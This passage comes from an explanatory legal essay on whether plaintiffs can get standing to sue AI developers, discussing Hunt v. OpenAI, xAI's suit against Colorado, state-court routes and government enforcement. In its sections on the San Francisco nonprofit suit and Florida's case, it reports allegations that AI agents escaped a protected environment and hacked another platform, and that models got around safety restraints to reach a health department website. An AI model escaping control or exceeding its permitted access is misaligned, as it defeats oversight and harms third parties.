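Other judges have resisted the method because nearly every government decision slightly raises somebody's risk of something. If any increase were enough, most people could sue over nearly any decision. The D.C. Circuit itself began to require both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to presume that at least one of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members would visit the forests at issue. The group had to identify a member whom the government's action would harm. An organization in NRDC's position cannot do that, because nobody knows which members will get cancer.

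The method would fit a catastrophic AI risk even less well. In *NRDC*, both sides had estimates of the same order of magnitude, based on atmospheric science and cancer statistics. Nothing comparable exists for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38 percent. Even the lower figure is 760 times the risk that NRDC's members faced. But both figures are judgments about all AI development over many decades, and a court would need to know how much of the risk comes from the defendant.

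An organization suing over extinction is also in no better position than one person, because pooling its members' risks does not raise the chance that at least one of them is harmed. Skin cancer cases are roughly independent, so a tiny risk to each of many members makes it nearly certain that somebody falls ill, but an extinction would kill all the members together. With a 0.38 percent chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths among half a million members is 1,900, but the chance that at least one member dies of this cause is still only 0.38 percent.

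### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, tried something close to this after spending two years trying to get AI legislation through the state legislature. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He asked for an order keeping the company's products out of Hawaii until it showed that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. In his Scientific American essay, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he called this a pause rather than a ban and listed conditions such as restoring the company's earlier commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research.

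Judge Jill Otake dismissed the complaint that September, in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). On imminence, she emphasized the words "could", "may", "might" and "potential" in Hunt's allegations about jobs, tourism, the Hawaiian language, military infrastructure and misinformation. She thought each harm depended on a long chain of possibilities and was too vague to be concrete.

Hunt had no personal stake either, because he had not shown that AI would affect him differently from other residents. He relied instead on his expertise in AI safety. Otake cited a 1988 Ninth Circuit decision against a computer specialist who feared that a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning would start a war by mistake. That court had found his professional insight irrelevant. Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts accept technical expertise and sustained involvement in an issue as grounds for standing, but Otake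 replied that he had to meet the stricter federal standard.

She also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal judge dismissed a sprawling complaint about AI's dangers to humanity. He acknowledged that AI may raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

On redressability, OpenAI pointed out that its competitors would keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market and that an order against a major contributor to a problem should be enough. Otake sided with OpenAI. That seems right for the economic harms Hunt described, because an employer who wants to replace a clerk with a chatbot can switch to another chatbot, but it would be wrong as a rule for every AI harm. In April 2026 a California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked because his ex-girlfriend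 alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. State courts do not apply Article III, but she feared one specific user, and OpenAI controlled his account.

Otake let Hunt amend all but one of his claims. Hunt filed an amended complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an injunction. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), OpenAI argued that the harms were still potential future harms and that barring it from Hawaii would not fix them. The legal press does not appear to have reported a ruling on the amended complaint.

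### Extinction as a personal injury

A plaintiff could fix part of the problem with Hunt's case by suing over the threat of their own death rather than harm to Hawaii's economy, because death is a concrete and personal injury. But an extinction would kill everyone, which makes the complaint look like a generalized grievance.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that this objection is weaker than it sounds. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a lobbying group disclose its members, contributions and spending. Every voter in the country lacked the same information, but six justices held that a harm can support standing when it is "concrete, though widely shared". A footnote in *Spokeo* gives the example of a mass tort, a wrong such as a defective drug that injures thousands of people. The victims suffer the same kind of harm, but each suffers it individually.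 The bar excludes suits based on an abstract interest in seeing the law obeyed, and a person's interest in staying alive is not abstract. Some current justices may disagree. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in a 2007 climate case, thought that global warming hardly fit the requirement of a particularized injury because it harms humanity at large.

Imminence is probably a harder obstacle. The plaintiff's best argument is that courts should accept a lower probability when the harm is worse. The D.C. Circuit reasoned this way in a 1996 case about forest fires, and the Second Circuit did so in 2003, when it let a consumer challenge a policy that allowed meat from sick cattle into the food supply despite the danger of mad cow disease. Kavanaugh's reckless-driver example in *TransUnion* also assumes that the woman can sue after a crash, but nobody could sue after an extinction. However, *Clapper*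 rules out finding standing on the ground that nobody could sue otherwise, and if courts accepted lower probabilities for worse harms, a severe enough harm could support a lawsuit on almost any theory.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii's federal court to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which they feared would create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September because the US contribution to the project was too small to trigger the environmental review they wanted. On appeal in 2010, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing because his fear was speculative, the European laboratory CERN controlled the collider, and the lack of an environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction.

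AI plaintiffs have better evidence than Wagner had. Physicists who reviewed the collider found no danger, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Otake observed that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. But a general warning is far from enough to show that one company's next model creates a substantial risk. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with test results for a specific system and its release date. A lawyer could compare releasing a model to the facts of *NRDC*, where the pesticide was about to go into the air, even though the members might not have developed cancer for decades.

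### What the climate cases had that AI cases lack

Hunt's argument about major contributors came from *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which states and environmental groups challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that Massachusetts had standing. American cars produced only about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but the majority held that the remedy only had to slow global warming, not reverse it.

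The majority relied on two things that Hunt did not have. Massachusetts was a state, which the Court said deserved "special solicitude", and rising seas were taking land that it owned. The Clean Air Act also gave it a procedural right to challenge the agency's refusal. A plaintiff with such a right can meet a looser standard for immediacy and redressability, and Otake distinguished the case on this ground. Someone who sues an AI developer for ordinary negligence has no such right. A state would have a better chance than Hunt if AI were threatening its property, but the Supreme Court has recently been wary of giving states special treatment.

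A claim brought without the statute failed in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). Twenty-one young people claimed a constitutional right to a climate capable of sustaining human life and wanted the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The Ninth Circuit accepted that some of them had concrete injuries, including one who had repeatedly evacuated a home because of flooding, and found enough evidence to let them try to prove that federal policies were a cause. It still ordered dismissal, by two votes to one, for lack of redressability. The majority found that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not by itself prevent the plaintiffs' injuries, and that a judge has no power to design and supervise a national energy policy for decades. The dissenting judge compared the government to one that sees an asteroid approaching and shuts down the only defenses. The Supreme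 Court declined to revive the case in March 2025.

Together, these two reasons make it hard for a plaintiff suing over extinction risk to request an order that would both prevent the harm and be within a court's power to enforce. An order against a single developer is simple enough for a judge to enforce, but competitors may build the same system a few months later. An order broad enough to restrain the whole industry would require the court to set safety standards and check compliance for years, which is close to what *Juliana* ruled out. Hunt's conditions on research spending and corporate governance would have raised the same problem even against one company.

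The narrow order is the better choice. Courts order one polluter to stop even when others pollute the same river, and in *Massachusetts* the Court treated a partial reduction in risk as a remedy. A delay of a few months might count as a remedy if the plaintiff could show that one model was unusually dangerous and that the developer or a regulator would use the time to make it safer. Without that evidence, the developer's competitors are a good reason to doubt that the order would help, so redressability may be a bigger obstacle than imminence.

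### When the AI company is the plaintiff

A company that objects to an AI law can establish standing much more easily. It can sue before the law is enforced against it if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), which involved an Ohio ban on false statements in election campaigns. After *First Choice*, a developer that receives a demand for information may also be able to sue without waiting for a court order, though it would need to show that the demand itself burdens a constitutional right.

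On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Colorado law due to take effect on June 30. The law required developers of AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that each violation carried a $20,000 penalty and that only the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, could enforce the law. xAI claimed that building a model is a form of expression and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts. Weiser had called the law "really problematic", but a prosecutor's doubts about a law do not protect a company unless he commits to not enforcing it against that company.

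A company can sue over a fine it has not received, while Hunt cannot sue over dangers he thinks could be catastrophic. The difference follows from *Lujan*, and it makes some sense because an order against one official would completely remove the threat to xAI. Scalia had argued for years that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities against the majority, and that the majority can protect itself through elections. But a company that thinks a legislature has regulated too much can ask a judge to intervene, while people who think it has regulated too little mostly have to go back to the legislature, where Hunt had already failed.

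xAI's threat has receded since it sued. The Justice Department joined the case on its side on April 24, and three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. According to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), xAI does not have to file that motion until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

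Courts assess standing as of the day a plaintiff sues, so these changes do not undo whatever standing xAI had in April, but they may make the case moot by leaving no live dispute to decide. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws, notes that the replacement drops many of the provisions xAI challenged. The suit remained active after the change, and LawFuel reported that the suspension also covers the new law. *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, from the law firm McDermott, predicts that both xAI and the Justice Department will challenge the replacement. If they do, they will need to show that the new law's own terms pose a credible threat. Those terms include a 60-day period for companies to correct violations before the attorney general can act.

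## Where to turn when federal standing fails

Article III binds only federal courts, so a plaintiff who cannot satisfy it should usually look first to a state court. Each state decides who may sue in its courts, and some allow suits over a legal violation even if it caused no further harm.

### Illinois's biometric law

The most important state law of this kind for AI is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, and forbids them to sell or otherwise profit from the data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly.

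In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. She did not claim that anyone had misused the print. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a violation of the boy's rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act was enough to sue. The justices reasoned that people can't replace a thumbprint as they can a stolen card number, so making them wait for further harm would defeat a law meant to prevent it.

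The weakness of this approach is that damages can be very large. The fast-food chain White Castle estimated in 2023 that it could owe more than $17 billion for repeatedly scanning the fingerprints of about 9,500 workers. Illinois legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. At $5,000 each, those workers would receive about $47.5 million in total.

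### When the defendant prefers federal court

Companies sued in state court often prefer federal court, and they can move ("remove") a case there if it could have started there. But whoever asks a federal court to take a case must prove that the court has the power to hear it. After removal, that party is the defendant, so the company must show that the plaintiff has standing. If it can't, the judge sends the case back to state court ("remands" it) instead of dismissing it. The company can therefore end up arguing that the plaintiff suffered a real injury while the plaintiff denies it, which reverses their usual positions.

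In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), Melissa Thornley and others sued Clearview, which had scraped billions of photos from the internet to build a facial recognition tool that it sold to police. They sued in an Illinois court, relying only on the state's ban on profiting from biometric data, and defined their class as people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview removed the case to federal court, but the Seventh Circuit sent it back to state court for lack of Article III standing.

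A year earlier, the same court had held that taking a fingerprint without consent is a concrete injury. If Thornley had pleaded lack of consent, Clearview could probably have kept the case in federal court. A class that disclaims any concrete injury, as Thornley's did, gives up damages for such an injury and may have to leave out its strongest claims.

Clearview later settled two other suits under the same Act. In 2022 it settled a state case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, agreeing to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its face database and not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement of a class action. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the class received a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million,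 which would pay out if Clearview went public or found a buyer. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the deal, which did not require Clearview to stop collecting faces.

Other states have stricter standing rules. In March 2026 a New York trial judge dismissed a woman's suit against a debt collector that she said had reported false information about her account. According to Orrick's *New York court rules procedural FCRA violation without alleged damages insufficient* (2026), she admitted in her complaint that she lacked Article III standing and asked only for statutory damages. The judge applied New York's standing rule, which also requires actual harm. The plaintiff had not alleged that anyone had seen her credit report or that the error had affected her score, so she was in much the same position as the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*.

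Beske (2026) finds in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* that more and more states are moving toward the federal standard. Appeals courts in California and Massachusetts have allowed suits under federal consumer laws without the injury a federal court would require. But in November 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court, which decided *Rosenbach*, rejected a federal claim against Walgreens because the risk of future injury was speculative. Plaintiffs therefore have to check which legislature created their right as well as which court will hear the case.

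### The San Francisco suit

Four nonprofits are suing in state court to stop the development of more powerful AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins by alleging that in July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want to bar each developer from building or deploying anything more capable than its best system when they sued. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones.

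California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers with no injured client were filing frivolous suits against small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property as a result of the practice.

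In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court explained that the voters borrowed injury in fact from federal law, but not traceability or redressability. This helps the nonprofits a great deal because they don't have to show, as Hunt did, that an order would probably prevent the harm, though they must still show that the companies' practices caused their losses. The California rule is stricter in other ways. Only an economic loss counts, so a well-founded fear of dying would not be enough, and an organization can't rely on its members' losses.

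The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The Supreme Court's decision in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* would probably defeat that argument in federal court, but the California decision supports it.

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's policy of discouraging referrals to doctors outside its network. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours advising members, dealing with Aetna and writing to regulators. The California Supreme Court held that an employer loses something of economic value when it moves salaried staff off other projects, even if its payroll stays the same. The time counts if the organization spends it responding to a threat to a genuine, preexisting mission,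 but not if it spends it on the lawsuit or on preparing for it. The association had started responding to the policy about two years before it sued.

Public Citizen has done consumer advocacy for decades, so it should be able to show an existing mission. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so it may find it harder to identify other projects its staff had to abandon. All four groups would be wise to produce timesheets.

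The companies have a good argument for narrowing the California rule. Evans relied heavily on the broad reading of *Havens* that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a year later, and Proposition 64 declared an intent to limit suits to people injured under the standards of the federal Constitution. But a trial judge in San Francisco must follow Evans's decision until the California Supreme Court changes it, so the argument will matter more on appeal.

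Moving the case to federal court would not help the companies much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California, and a defendant sued in its home state ordinarily can't remove a case solely because the parties are from different states. The companies could argue that the claims depend on federal law, but would then have to prove that the nonprofits have Article III standing. No court had ruled on the complaint by the day after it was filed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The press does not appear to have reported a ruling or a removal since.

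Proving that the companies are breaking the law will probably be harder. The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and argue that the conduct is also a public nuisance. No statute plainly forbids building a more capable model. Suing five leading developers at once partly answers the objection about competitors that Hunt faced, though developers abroad could continue. A state judge may also be as reluctant to supervise an entire industry as the judges in *Juliana* were, even though Article III does not apply in state court.

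### Enforcement by governments

A government that sues under its own law doesn't need to find an injured resident, because the violation itself injures the government's interest in having its laws obeyed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, though not to establish standing, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh the injury. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

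In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid settled FTC charges that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Under *Lyons*, a customer seeking the same order in federal court would have had to show a real and immediate threat of being wrongly flagged again.

State attorneys general have similar powers. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of misleading families about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. A short paragraph on the office's authority to enforce Florida's consumer protection law in the public interest is enough to establish the right to sue. The complaint also disclaims any federal claim, which makes removal to federal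 court harder.

The case went to federal court anyway. By July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon, and the state was asking for it to be returned to Highlands County (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

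Uthmeier then asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, September 28, 2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites several incidents in which OpenAI's models got around safety restraints, including unauthorized access to an Australian health department's website. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". It had recently announced that it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which may weaken the case for an urgent order. According to Bot Mutiny, which relied on Reuters, eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and the motion was still pending in mid-November.

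Uthmeier is asking for something close to what Hunt wanted in Hawaii, and he won't have to show that AI threatens him more than it does other Floridians. But residents can't make an attorney general sue, and officials can lose interest or change their position. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. Agencies also have far too few investigators to check every company, and many violations can't be seen from outside the company. Officials tend to choose cases that voters understand, and Florida's complaint is mostly about children, suicide and mass shootings.

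### Who decides what counts as an injury

Congress could give private plaintiffs more grounds to sue, but the justices disagree about how far that power extends. The *TransUnion* majority held that Congress can give people legal protection against a real harm but cannot turn something harmless into an injury by passing a law.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that courts traditionally let people sue over any violation of a right that belonged to them personally, and required proof of damage only when the duty was owed to the whole community. The Fair Credit Reporting Act creates duties to each consumer, so in his view all 8,185 class members could sue. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two of the other dissenters, would have kept the requirement of a concrete injury but deferred to Congress whenever it could reasonably have thought that a violation causes harm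 or a risk of harm.

Beske argues that the *TransUnion* majority took from Congress the political decision of how early the law should act against a risk. Her main example is a 2003 law that forbids shops to print more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt, and lets customers sue for up to $1,000. Congress wanted to stop identity theft before it happened. The FTC can enforce the law, but it is unlikely to learn about a receipt in somebody's pocket, so Congress gave customers a financial incentive to notice violations and sue. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every court has held that a customer who merely receives a receipt that breaks this law has no injury.

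The same problem will arise with AI. Suppose Congress required companies to delete face scans within 30 days and let people sue those that didn't. A person whose scan stayed on a server for a year would probably have no standing to seek damages unless someone used or disclosed it. An employee might report the violation to a regulator, but the people the law protects would have little reason to look for it. Schwartz argues more broadly in *Privacy Standing* that data privacy laws since the 1970s have mainly set rules for collecting, using, storing and disclosing personal data, and that many violations of those rules don't resemble any traditional wrong.

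Judges can also misjudge risks. Schwartz points out that a little over three months after the *Clapper* majority called surveillance of those plaintiffs speculative, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed widespread collection under section 702. Congress can hold hearings and commission studies before deciding which risks people should be able to sue over. But it also has an incentive to hand out rights to sue, because companies and courts bear the cost, and the *TransUnion* majority was right to want some limit. Kagan's test seems the best compromise, since it would let judges reject an absurd statute without requiring them to find an old tort for every new technology.

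Thomas also warned that TransUnion's victory might gain it little, because consumers could bring the same claims in state courts and companies could not remove them to federal court. The recent rulings in New York and Illinois suggest that companies will win some of those cases too.

### Writing a right that federal courts will enforce

Under the majority's rule, a legislator who wants private lawsuits over AI should define the violation as an event that closely resembles a traditional wrong. For example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* in *Kadrey v. Meta* let authors sue over removed copyright information, as Rakoff did in The Intercept's case. The judge allowed the claim because he considered the removal an interference with a property right, even though the DMCA right is comparatively new.

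A legislator who wants to protect job applicants from false AI-generated risk scores could ban keeping an inaccurate score or ban giving one to an employer. Under the first law, applicants whose scores were never shared would face the same standing problem as the people whose false terrorist alerts never left TransUnion's files. The second law would cover fewer violations, but a larger share of the people it covered could sue in federal court, because their injury would resemble defamation.

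Several bills introduced in the Congress that ends in January 2027 would let private people sue:

- The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, which resembles the traditional wrong of using someone's likeness without permission.
- The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or share them.
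- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. Plaintiffs would normally be suing over an injury or a loss, so few would have trouble with standing.
- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work without consent, including for training AI.

The last bill would face the most objections over standing, at least from companies whose models never revealed their training data. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one.

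The Administrative Procedure Act also lets any interested person petition an agency to make a rule, without showing an injury. The agency must respond within a reasonable time and briefly explain a refusal. *Massachusetts v. EPA* began with such a petition in 1999. But an agency can only make rules that Congress has authorized, and it can take years to answer. A petitioner who wants a federal court to review a refusal still needs standing, and judges give agencies a lot of deference when reviewing a decision not to act. In 2020 EPIC petitioned the FTC for rules on commercial AI. The FTC asked for public comments on a related proposal in 2022 but never adopted a rule from it.

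### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress has one established way to let an uninjured person into federal court. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can bring what is called a qui tam suit against someone who defrauded the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that these plaintiffs have standing because the government has assigned them part of its claim. The Court noted that such suits were common in England and in early America.

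An engineer could sue under the False Claims Act if her employer sold an AI system to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had passed safety tests. She would not need to have been harmed herself. But the law covers fraud on the government, so it wouldn't help if the company had lied only to the public.

Beske notes that the law professor Jonathan Siegel has proposed a way around *TransUnion*, in which Congress would convert statutory damages into qui tam claims so that a consumer would sue on the government's behalf. The proposal depends on qui tam suits surviving a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, holding that a person who brings such a suit exercises executive power without a constitutional appointment. The Eleventh Circuit heard argument in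 the appeal in December 2025, and the Justice Department defended the qui tam law.

Many environmental laws also let private people bring citizen suits against polluters, with any fines going to the U.S. Treasury. In these suits, though, the government does not assign its injury to the plaintiffs, so they need one of their own. *Lujan* was a citizen suit, and it failed because the plaintiffs had not shown such an injury. A citizen-suit provision in an AI safety law would therefore not help someone like Hunt unless he could show a personal injury.

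Even injured plaintiffs may lose the ability to bring citizen suits. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued xAI in Mississippi, alleging that it ran dozens of gas turbines without permits to power a data center near Memphis. Neighbors who breathe the exhaust have a much more conventional injury than people who fear superintelligence. But *Waiting 26 years 'for this shoe to drop'* (Phillis, 2026) reported in August that xAI was challenging citizen suits in general, arguing that the Constitution leaves enforcement of federal law to the President and federal agencies. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. It argued that shutting off power to AI that the military uses would harm national security, and that the NAACP should not be able to continue a case the administration wants dismissed.

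Three other pending cases raised similar challenges. In one, lawyers for a Tennessee town objected that an environmental group had filed 31 such suits since 2010, and argued that enforcement should belong to officials who answer to voters. Their argument is close to the majority's reasoning in *TransUnion*, but it would also block plaintiffs with undisputed injuries. Defenders of citizen suits reply that Congress created them because agencies lack resources and because the government is sometimes the polluter. The law professor David Adelman told Phillis that he would once have given the challenge almost no chance, but it is now "not implausible".

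The lawyer for the Tennessee town said he objects to suits whose fines go to the Treasury, not to civil rights cases that pay damages to victims. Congress could avoid his objection by making AI companies pay the people they harm, but those people would then have to show a concrete injury under *TransUnion*.
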